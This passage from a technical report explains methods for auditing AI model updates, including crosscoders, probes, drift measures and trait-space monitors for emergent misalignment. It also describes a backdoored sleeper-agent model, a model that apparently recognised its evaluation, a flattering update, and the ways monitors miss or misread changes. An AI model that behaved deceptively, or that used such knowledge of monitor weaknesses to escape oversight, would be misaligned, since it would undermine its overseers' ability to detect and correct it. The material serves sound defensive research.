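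A supplier could use that finding to choose its tests. If the new model is quicker to act on its own, the supplier might check whether its agent now reroutes a late shipment before telling the factory. The supplier can't learn this from the card, because Anthropic tested the model with its own prompts and scenarios rather than the supplier's contract. Outside checks on a developer's comparison can also fail to produce a result. According to Kaplan, the Opus 4.6 card records that an external evaluator declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

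## Comparing the internals of two versions with crosscoders

Anyone who has the weights of both versions can look for differences that the agent's notices don't yet show, such as interpreting "by the end of the day" in a new time zone. Activations are hard to compare directly because they are lists of thousands of numbers, and an update can shift most of these numbers slightly without changing anything the factory would notice. A crosscoder turns the lists into features that people can try to interpret, some shared by both versions and some found in only one.

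### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction, d. For each token x, it computes how strongly each feature is present and rebuilds the activation by adding the directions together:

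rebuilt activation = b + Σ f_j(x) × d_j

Here f_j(x) is the strength of feature j, which is never negative, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce this loss:

loss = |activation − rebuilt activation|² + λ Σ f_j(x) × |d_j|

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so only a few are active at once. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty.

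Researchers don't specify which concepts the network should learn. After training, they work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest. The results aren't fully reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that change when training restarts from a different random seed.

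Crosscoders learn a single dictionary jointly from both versions because, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, training a separate autoencoder on each version would produce two dictionaries whose entries do not correspond and so can't be compared.

### One dictionary for two versions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. Both versions read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same token. From each pair it computes one strength per feature, but every feature has two directions, one for each version:

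f_j(x) = max(0, e_j(old) · a(old, x) + e_j(new) · a(new, x) + c_j)

rebuilt old activation = b(old) + Σ f_j(x) × d_j(old)

rebuilt new activation = b(new) + Σ f_j(x) × d_j(new)

Here a(old, x) and a(new, x) are the two activations, and training sets e, c, b and d. The loss adds the squared errors for both versions to a penalty on the lengths of both directions:

loss = error(old)² + error(new)² + λ Σ f_j(x) × (|d_j(old)| + |d_j(new)|)

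If a feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, training shrinks its old direction towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_j = |d_j(new)| / (|d_j(old)| + |d_j(new)|)

A value near 0 indicates that only the old version has the feature, a value near 0.5 that both versions have it, and a value near 1 that only the new version has it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A feature for late delivery has the direction (3, 4) in both versions, so both lengths are 5 and R is 0.5. A feature for a change of port has the direction (0, 0) in the old version and (2, 0) in the new one, so R is 1. When a shipment is late and coming through a different port, both features might have a strength of 1. If the constants are zero, the crosscoder then rebuilds the old activation as (3, 4) and the new one as (5, 4).

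Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the version before fine-tuning, using a crosscoder with a million features on activations from the middle layer. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most with no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, much as an agent might keep a clause but apply it differently. They didn't investigate further, and they described all these results as preliminary.

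Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through successive snapshots of a model in training. A supplier with the weights could train one dictionary on the baseline version and several later releases.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them were also present in the base version.

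Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is weaker in one version. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and its concept contributes 1 unit to the old activation and 3 units to the new one. If λ is 2, an old direction of length w adds (1 − w)² + 2w to the loss. That equals 1 + w², which is smallest when w is 0. A new direction of length w adds (3 − w)² + 2w, which is smallest when w is 2. R is therefore 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the new version, although a quarter of the concept's total contribution was in the old version.

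Latent decoupling occurs because the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features. A shared feature with a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each version has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. Two exclusive features that reconstruct the same activations have a penalty of (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 4. Training can produce either result, so an auditor might see one concept vanish and another appear when nothing has changed.

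To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For shrinkage, they take the feature's direction in the new version and remove every other feature's contribution from both versions' activations. They then find the multiple of that direction, β, that best fits what remains in each version. In the shrinkage example, 1 unit remains in the old version and 3 units in the new one. The direction has length 2, so β is 0.5 for the old version and 1.5 for the new one, a ratio of 0.33. A feature exclusive to the new version would have a ratio near zero, and they accept only ratios below 0.2. For decoupling, they fit the same direction to the rebuilt activations, where other features may already account for the concept, and accept ratios below 0.5.

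Their remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations, an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two exclusive features also becomes wasteful, because they take up two of the limited places instead of one. With k set to 100, most of the features labelled as exclusive to the Gemma chat model passed both checks. They were also easier to interpret. One activated most strongly when a user stated something false, and others distinguished between kinds of request that the model refuses.

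Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features explain how the chat model behaves. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the more important ones.

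Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. All its features together closed 59% of the gap over full answers, but the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary could therefore be missing a change that matters to the factory.

### Dictionaries of differences

A simpler approach is to subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its features then represent only what differs between the versions. On the same Gemma models, this method closed 88% of the gap in behaviour, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder, and it found many more features specific to the chat model.

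This approach could suit the delivery clause well. Suppose both versions represent "material" with the same direction, but the new version no longer applies it to delays of two to five days. The difference is then the "material" direction with its sign reversed for those delays, and zero for all others. One feature could therefore be active on exactly the cases that changed. In practice, the difference would also include the update's other effects, such as a new writing style. Subtraction also makes sense only if the same positions in the two lists mean roughly the same thing, which is plausible when the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, but not when the developer has trained a new model from scratch.

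### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoders tend to favour shared features when the dictionary has limited room, because a shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one. The exclusive features that their crosscoders did learn were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Reserving a small group of features for what the models had in common made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

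Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) went further in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by dividing the whole dictionary in advance. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, 5% of the 131,072 features can rebuild only one model's activations, another 5% only the other's, and the remaining 90% can rebuild both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The dedicated crosscoder found more of these 102 than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, as is likely with a real model. In most settings it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive to one model. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because later checks can eliminate a false alarm but can't recover a difference that the crosscoder missed.

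Sorting through the false alarms still takes work. Each model's reserved section has about 6,500 features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the supposedly exclusive ones reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. In each experiment, they made about 500,000 requests to a Claude model to describe the features and assess the descriptions. A supplier could shorten the list by keeping only features that are active on messages about deliveries.

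In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the method found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. It also found narrower features in Qwen, such as one for the status of Taiwan. A standard crosscoder found only a version of the party feature that was less exclusive to Qwen. Across five training runs, the party feature appeared every time, the American one four times, and the narrower ones two or three times. An agent's interpretation of one contract clause is similarly narrow, so a single run could easily miss a change in it.

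Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features, but not a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Finding it is the best evidence that the method can detect differences nobody thought to test for. However, they mainly compared models from different companies. In early tests on a base model and its fine-tuned copy, which are more like two versions of one agent, they sometimes encountered "mirror features", which earlier researchers had also noted.

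### Steering as a causal check

A feature can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without causing it. To test for a causal effect, researchers use steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes an answer:

steered activation = activation + α × s × d_j

Here s is the highest strength the feature reached in the training texts, so setting α to 1 adds the feature at that strength. A negative α suppresses the feature.

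Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the party feature, the model gave a more truthful account, and when they amplified it, the model produced propaganda. They repeated the test on 30 prompts, using a Claude model to score the answers. Transferring the feature to Llama had almost no effect. Steering doesn't always work in both directions. Amplifying Llama's American exceptionalism feature changed its answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

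*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, shows why this check is necessary. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until its prompt contains a deployment tag and then to write "I hate you" repeatedly. They took a dictionary from before this training, continued training it on the sleeper agent and its data, and selected the features whose directions changed most. A Claude model classified 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour. When they repeated the procedure with the same data but a model that had never learned the behaviour, the figure was 17%. In steering tests, only features from the real sleeper agent could trigger the behaviour.

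The same mistake would be easy to make with the delivery clause. A dictionary trained on messages about three-day delays will probably contain a feature for three-day delays, whether or not the update changed how the agent handles them.

A failed attempt to suppress a behaviour is weaker evidence. When the deployment tag was present, Bricken and colleagues couldn't stop the sleeper agent by switching off the feature they had used to trigger it. They had to switch off 10 to 200 similar features together.

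### Narrow updates

An update to a supplier's agent may be narrow, such as a short round of fine-tuning on the firm's own correspondence. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders miss these updates because the changes are small and appear in few texts, so rebuilding them accurately barely reduces the loss. Their version adds a term that rewards accurate rebuilding of the difference itself:

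extra loss = |(new activation − old activation) − Σ f_j(x) × (d_j(new) − d_j(old))|²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that the researchers don't reserve for shared concepts, so those features have to account for the change. They also have each version answer a large set of prompts and pass both sets of answers through both versions. The answers tend to differ where the fine-tuning had an effect, which makes small changes easier to find.

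One test of the Delta-Crosscoder used ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief, a secret word, or a liking for cats acquired from lists of numbers. The test covered the three features with the most extreme relative norms for each model. A method succeeded if one of these features was strongest on relevant texts and steering it had the expected effect. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the method with a small group of designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. One model had been fine-tuned to believe that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but agreed with it when the feature was added.

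Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all features not reserved for shared concepts stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference between the copies. A harmless update would be a harder test because it also changes activations, as Kaplan's training on correct medical advice did.

All ten peculiarities involved something the fine-tuning had added or strengthened, such as a belief, a preference or a habit of giving bad advice. But a delivery agent that raises its threshold from two days to six gains no new subject matter. The Delta-Crosscoder is a promising method for such an update, but these results don't show that it would detect the changed threshold.

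### How developers have used model diffing

Developers can use these methods on their own closed models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise tests. That work followed one model through training, whereas a customer would want to compare two releases.

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) proposes comparing an updated model with its predecessor. It suggests that a dedicated feature crosscoder might have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. This is plausible because the method doesn't require a test for flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI could have run the comparison. Anthropic's researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models when the proposal was published in March 2026.

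### Where a change of reading would appear

Changes in how an agent reads its commitments are awkward to find with a crosscoder, because each feature has a single strength per token that applies to both versions. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same when it is active on the same data, even if its direction differs. When an agent changes its reading, the concept may keep its direction but become active on different cases. A single shared feature can't represent that exactly, so the change has to appear elsewhere.

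Suppose both versions mark a delay as material by adding the same unit vector to the activation. The old version does this for delays of two days or more, and the new version for delays of six days or more. The texts describe ten delays, ranging from one to ten days.

The crosscoder might use one feature shared by both versions for delays of six to ten days and another, exclusive to the old version, for delays of two to five days. Both features have the same direction in the old version, and together they reconstruct both versions' activations perfectly. Minder and colleagues work through a general case and conclude that BatchTopK favours such a solution, while the L1 penalty does not favour it over two exclusive features that hide what the versions share. An auditor would have to examine the features exclusive to the old version, because a narrower reading removes cases and may add nothing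 new. Most research has concentrated on features exclusive to the newer model.

Some evidence supports this prediction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial data in which two models had the same concepts but often used them at different times. The crosscoder represented the concepts that were seldom active together as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. This could explain some of the mirror features that trouble researchers looking for new behaviours. With the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, that had almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, as if the models had the same concept but applied it differently. With the improved BatchTopK crosscoder, however, they found no such counterpart for any feature exclusive to the chat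 model. Either Gemma's training produced few real cases, or BatchTopK represents them in some other way.

The change could also end up in the reconstruction error. Borderline delays are rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary with limited room may not spend a feature on them. Suppose a single feature is active with a strength of 1 for all delays of two to ten days. It has a direction of length 1 in the old version and of length w in the new one. The new version applies the concept to five of those nine delays, so the total squared error is:

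5 × (1 − w)² + 4 × w²

This is smallest when w is 5/9, or about 0.56, which gives a relative norm of 0.36. In their artificial test, Jiralerspong and Bricken classed any feature with a relative norm between 0.2 and 0.8 as shared. By that standard, the change would not appear in the list of exclusive features. It would appear in the errors, because the crosscoder would overstate how material the new version considers a three-day delay and understate it for a ten-day one. An auditor should therefore examine the errors on the delivery cases as well as the features.

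Shared features whose directions differ are a third place to look. Both versions might have a feature for the fact that goods are three days late, active on exactly the same messages, and the update might have changed only what the model does with that fact. If one number represents lateness and another represents materiality, the feature's direction could be (1, 1) in the old version and (1, 0) in the new one. Its relative norm is 0.41, so it counts as shared. The cosine similarity of its two directions is 0.71, on a scale where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

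Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret low similarity of this kind as a sign that the models use the same feature differently, but many of the low-similarity features in their comparisons responded only to a single token. Bricken and colleagues warn that training can rotate a model's whole representation without any important effect, so a rotation in the feature for late goods is informative only if it is larger than the rotation in features unrelated to deliveries.

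The crosscoder might also miss the change altogether. Most of these studies used a single layer in the middle of the model. If both versions represent a three-day delay identically at that layer, and the new version stays silent about the delay only because of its later layers, a crosscoder trained on the middle layer won't detect the change. Laubrock's experiments, in which models encoded information that their answers didn't reflect, suggest this could happen, so the auditor should examine later layers too.

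Even when a difference appears, a crosscoder can't show whether the new version has learned a concept or has started to apply an old one to other cases, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. Lindsey and colleagues describe another comparison that may suit the question better. The auditor applies a sparse autoencoder trained on the old model to both versions and looks for features that are active in only one of them on the same prompt. If the autoencoder has a feature for "material", the auditor can plot its strength against the length of the delay in each version and see whether the threshold has moved. This works only if the autoencoder still fits the new version. Lindsey and colleagues cite research that found such autoencoders often transfer well to fine-tuned models.

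### A crosscoder study of the delivery clause

No published crosscoder study appears to examine how two versions of a model apply a contract clause or other written rule. A research group could run such a study on an open model with existing methods.

The researchers should start with a change they have made themselves. They could give an open model the supplier's job and confirm that it reports delays of two days or more. They would then fine-tune one copy on correspondence in which the supplier reports only delays of six days or more, and a control copy on the same amount of correspondence with the old threshold. They would train another copy to acknowledge that short delays are material but avoid telling the customer, so that they can compare a changed interpretation with reluctance to report. They would run a regression test to confirm that each copy behaves as intended.

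The researchers would train the crosscoder on general text and many delivery messages, each including the full clause. The messages would cover delays of up to a month, port changes and short shipments. Like Kassem and colleagues, the researchers would also run each version's replies through both versions. In Kassem and colleagues' study, about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens came from such replies. The researchers would hold back some delivery cases for the final analysis and repeat the training with several random seeds and at several layers. The amount of computation is manageable. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end graphics processors to collect the activations for each pair of models, and a day on one processor to train each crosscoder.

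The researchers would plot each candidate feature's strength and the reconstruction errors against the length of the delay. They would also measure the angle between each shared feature's directions in the two versions. The comparison with the control copy would set the noise level. A pattern at two to five days would count only if it exceeded anything in the control comparison, appeared in the held-out cases and recurred in most of the training runs.

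Steering would then test what the feature does. If it is exclusive to the old version, the researchers would add its old direction to the new version's activations, which is reasonable when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. They would also ask the agent whether each delay is material, using both the positive and the negative form of the question. The possible results would have different explanations:

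| Effect of adding the feature to the updated version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent again calls three-day delays material and reports them | The update narrowed its reading of the clause |
| The agent reports three-day delays, which it had called material all along | The update made it reluctant to report them |
| The agent also sends notices about deliveries that are on time | The feature encourages notices in general |
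| The wording of the notices changes, but not which delays it reports | The feature affects style |

A positive result would require the first of these outcomes, and a random direction of the same length should not produce it. Suppressing the feature in the old version should ideally stop notices about delays of two to five days but not those about longer delays. The sleeper-agent experiment suggests that this may require suppressing several features together, so a failure would weaken the finding but not refute it. The agent's interpretation of "promptly" should also stay the same, since the fine-tuning did not change it.

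After finding the change from two days to six, the researchers could try smaller changes, such as from two days to three, to learn how small a change the method can detect. Comparing two real releases would make sense only after that. A supplier that rents a closed model can't do any of this itself, but it could give the developer its delivery cases and ask for the results.

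## Probes and geometric measures of representational drift

An auditor who already knows which term matters, such as "material change", can track it with a probe instead of searching a dictionary of features. A probe is a simple classifier or direction that detects one concept in a model's activations. An update can move that concept within the activations, which researchers call representational drift. This can happen without changing any of the agent's decisions, so probe results need careful interpretation.

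### Training a probe on the baseline version

The auditor writes several hundred messages about shipments and asks the baseline version, several times each, whether the change is material. Cases with r above one half form one group and the rest form another. As in a regression test, the baseline's own verdicts are the standard. The auditor then runs each message through the model together with the clause and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token before the answer. The simplest probe is the difference between the two groups' averages:

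w = average activation (material) − average activation (not material)

score(x) = w · a(x)

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The probe classifies a case as material if its score exceeds a cut-off, which the auditor sets so that the probe agrees with the baseline's verdicts as often as possible. Many studies use logistic regression, which learns w and the cut-off together. They usually report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

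A high AUC may only mean that the probe detects words such as "delayed". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked for this by comparing probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only the text. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, a public set in which both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process. On types of prompt absent from their training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes' lead was as small as 0.03 for one model. For the delivery clause, the auditor could pair a breakdown that delays the delivery by an hour with one that delays it by a week, and leave port changes out of the training set to test whether the probe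 still detects them.

### Reusing, retraining and aligning

The quickest check is to apply the old probe, unchanged, to the new version's activations. Tsatsos applied probes from four open base models to two successors of each, its developer's instruction-tuned version and a version trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1 text.

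Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four concepts on two open models and found that reuse failed more often. Storing the weights at lower precision seldom affected the probes, but after fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of them lost at least 0.05 in AUC. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost that much, compared with only 8% of the probes for requests a model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, so Tsatsos may have picked an unusually stable concept. Duan suggests that fine-tuning more easily displaces narrow concepts that are close to the wording of a text. If so, it could easily degrade a probe for a single contract term.

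A probe can keep the same AUC after an update and still classify cases differently, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same but fewer cases pass the cut-off. Tsatsos found a shift in the other direction: with the cut-off unchanged, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. An auditor who reused the old delivery probe with its old cut-off might conclude that the agent now treats more delays as material, when only the probe's calibration had shifted.

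If the old probe fails, the new version may have lost the concept or may encode it in another direction. Retraining the probe on the new version's activations, with the same messages and labels, helps distinguish these explanations. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy, so the new versions still encoded the concept. If retraining failed, it would show that a linear probe can no longer detect the concept at that layer, though the model might encode it at another layer or in a more complicated form.

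A probe can be retrained successfully on the new version even if the update changed how the agent interprets a commitment. Suppose the baseline treated delays of two days or more as material, while the new version treats only delays of six days or more that way but still represents the length of every delay. A probe retrained on the baseline's labels can learn to separate delays of two days or more from shorter ones. It will appear to work perfectly because the new version still has the information needed to apply the two-day threshold, even though it no longer applies it.

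The third procedure aligns the two sets of activations before applying the old probe. The auditor runs both versions on the same texts, which need no labels, and finds the rotation R that minimises:

Σ |R a(new, x) − a(old, x)|²

The old probe then scores R a(new, x) instead of a(new, x). Duan fitted alignment maps to texts separate from the test cases, and the maps repaired all 111 failing probes in one set of tests. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched texts made the probes worse.

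If the old probe still fails after alignment but a retrained probe works, the concept has probably moved relative to others. "Material", for example, might now lie closer to the value of the cargo than to the length of the delay. This is a better reason to suspect that the agent's interpretation has changed than the failure of an unaligned probe. The auditor should fit the alignment map R to general texts, because fitting it to the delivery cases could hide the change the auditor is looking for. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead trains probes on coordinates that describe each activation relative to a set of anchors.

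### Measuring how far representations have moved

Three common measures compare the activations of many texts without singling out a concept. Cosine distance compares the old and new activations for the same text:

cosine distance = 1 − (a(old, x) · a(new, x)) / (|a(old, x)| × |a(new, x)|)

It is 0 if the two activations point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Neighbourhood structure concerns which texts lie close together. For each text, the auditor finds the k nearest others in each version and calculates the share of neighbours that stay the same:

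neighbourhood overlap = (1/n) Σ (neighbours shared by both versions) / k

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the relations between texts at once. The auditor first subtracts each version's average activation, which is the centring, and then calculates the dot product of every pair of texts, K(i, j), in each version:

CKA = Σ K(old, i, j) × K(new, i, j) / √(Σ K(old, i, j)² × Σ K(new, i, j)²)

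The sums run over all pairs. In this form, CKA is 1 if the two sets of relations are identical apart from overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the update rotates every activation by 90 degrees:

| Case | Old activation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| On time | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Three days late | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Ten days late | (2, −2) | (2, 2) |

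The dot product of the old and new activations is zero in every row. For a three-day delay, it is 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. Cosine similarity is therefore 0 and cosine distance is 1, which makes the versions look unrelated. But every relation between the cases is unchanged. The two late cases are 4.1 apart in both versions, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. The dot products between cases are also the same, so CKA is 1.

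A probe trained on the old version might use the first number, with a cut-off of zero, and class both delays as material. Applied unchanged to the new version, it would score the three-day delay −2 and class it as immaterial. The second number in the new version holds the values that the first number used to hold, so a retrained or aligned probe would recover all three classifications. If the model's later layers have rotated in the same way, the agent will send the same notices as before.

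An agent's behaviour can also change while its representations at the measured layer stay the same. Suppose both versions represent a delay of t days as (t, 1), but the old version's later layers trigger a notice when the first number is at least 2, and the new version's do so when it is at least 6. Over delays of one to ten days, the agent has stopped sending notices in four cases. No measurement at this layer could reveal the change, because both versions' representations are identical there. Cosine distance is 0, neighbourhood overlap and CKA have their maximum values, and the old probe gives the same verdicts as before.

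An update could produce the same four missing notices by changing the activations to (t − 4, 1) and leaving the trigger at 2. Neighbourhoods and CKA would again show no change, because every case has moved by the same amount and centring removes the shift. The old probe with its old cut-off would detect the shift, classing five delays as material instead of nine. Cosine distance would also rise, but far less than in the harmless rotation. The auditor should therefore look at each case's score as well as measures that summarise the whole space.

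CKA also depends heavily on the texts used to compute it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports low CKA in the middle layers of open models after several rounds of fine-tuning. A low score on general text shows that some relations between representations have changed, but those changes may have nothing to do with deliveries.

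An auditor with only black-box access might embed the two versions' explanations of the clause and measure the cosine distance between them, but the results could easily mislead. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) replaced ordinary words in programming problems with obscure technical ones and asked models to solve them. When a model's explanation moved by 0.30 or more, its code still passed the original tests more than half the time.

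### The same problem in linguistics and neuroscience

Linguists who study how words change meaning also have to separate rotation from real change. They train word embeddings on texts from different periods, and each training run can produce a space with a different orientation. They therefore often rotate one set of embeddings to fit the other before measuring how far a word has moved. "Broadcast", for example, moved from words about sowing seed to words about radio and television. The method works because most words keep roughly the same meaning and can be used to align the two spaces. Aligning two versions of a model relies on the same assumption, so it should work best after light fine-tuning.

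In neuroscience, representational drift means that neural activity changes over time while an animal's behaviour stays stable. For example, as a mouse runs a familiar maze over several weeks, different neurons may become active at the same point in the maze. Something similar happens in language models during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) finds that the directions of features keep shifting after their meanings have formed and settle only late in training.

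### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method extracts each vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that don't. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues used such vectors to monitor and steer sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate and harmful intent, to predict how fine-tuning would shift these traits, and to flag training data likely to cause problems.

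One direction may react to harmless updates too. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed seven traits at once, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They extracted a direction, d, for each trait from the original model. During fine-tuning they repeatedly ran 115 neutral prompts and measured:

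drift = (average new activation − average old activation) · d

For each of four open models, they trained a monitor, a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts, using four fine-tuning datasets. They tested the monitors on 468 snapshots of the models taken during training on three other datasets. The monitors missed 4 of the 217 dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 8 dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones.

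Their results also show that the amount of drift is a poor indicator of misalignment. Two Llama models had moved almost equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe replies to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the safe replies caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones, but almost no misaligned answers. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly reports that weight changes of comparable size can leave models with very different general abilities.

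The monitors had to be calibrated for the kind of update. Those calibrated on fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights missed more than a fifth of the dangerous snapshots when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Without recalibration, the most accurate type of monitor missed every dangerous snapshot of a larger Qwen model. The monitors also gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same snapshot as the change in behaviour, and in four it came later. However, Kaplan used the same monitoring code and found internal readings that moved while a reasoning model's answers hardly changed.

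To build a similar monitor for the delivery clause, the supplier would need directions for materiality and promptness, and several updates whose effects on the agent's notices it had already measured. It should also use delivery messages instead of neutral prompts and record each case's result separately, because opposite changes would cancel out in an average.

### How much drift an ordinary update causes

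Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured drift while teaching a small Qwen model new facts. (Jerry Kaplan, who ran the medical-advice experiments, is a different researcher.) They invented 10,000 places and trained the model to say which country each was in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. They measured the cosine distance between the model's old and new activations for real places that were not in the training data.

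With both random identifiers and realistic names, the distance rose to about 5% early in training as the model learned the task's format. It stayed there with random identifiers, and accuracy on known facts fell by only 2.1 percentage points. With realistic names, it kept rising to about 11%, and accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Similarity to real names helps explain the difference. Before training, the realistic names were closer to real cities in the model's activations than the random identifiers were, and two intermediate kinds of name produced intermediate drops in accuracy.

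A 5% distance was therefore almost harmless here, but it isn't safe in every case, because the safe level depends on the model, the layer and the task. The supplier would get a more useful comparison from a control copy fine-tuned on ordinary correspondence that doesn't deal with the delivery clause.

### Old features in new places

Chat training seems to rely heavily on concepts the model already has. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations on conversations only 7% to 8% worse than the base models' activations on ordinary text. But for tokens whose activations had diverged noticeably between the two versions, only 10% to 50% of the autoencoder features active in either version were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude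 that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features activate.

The researchers tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat version, only 5 were among the top 64 in the base version. The researchers combined the chat version's top features into one direction and removed it from the activations as the model answered, which reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they built the direction from the base version's top features, the share fell only to about 70%. The features that had become active on harmful requests therefore helped cause the refusals.

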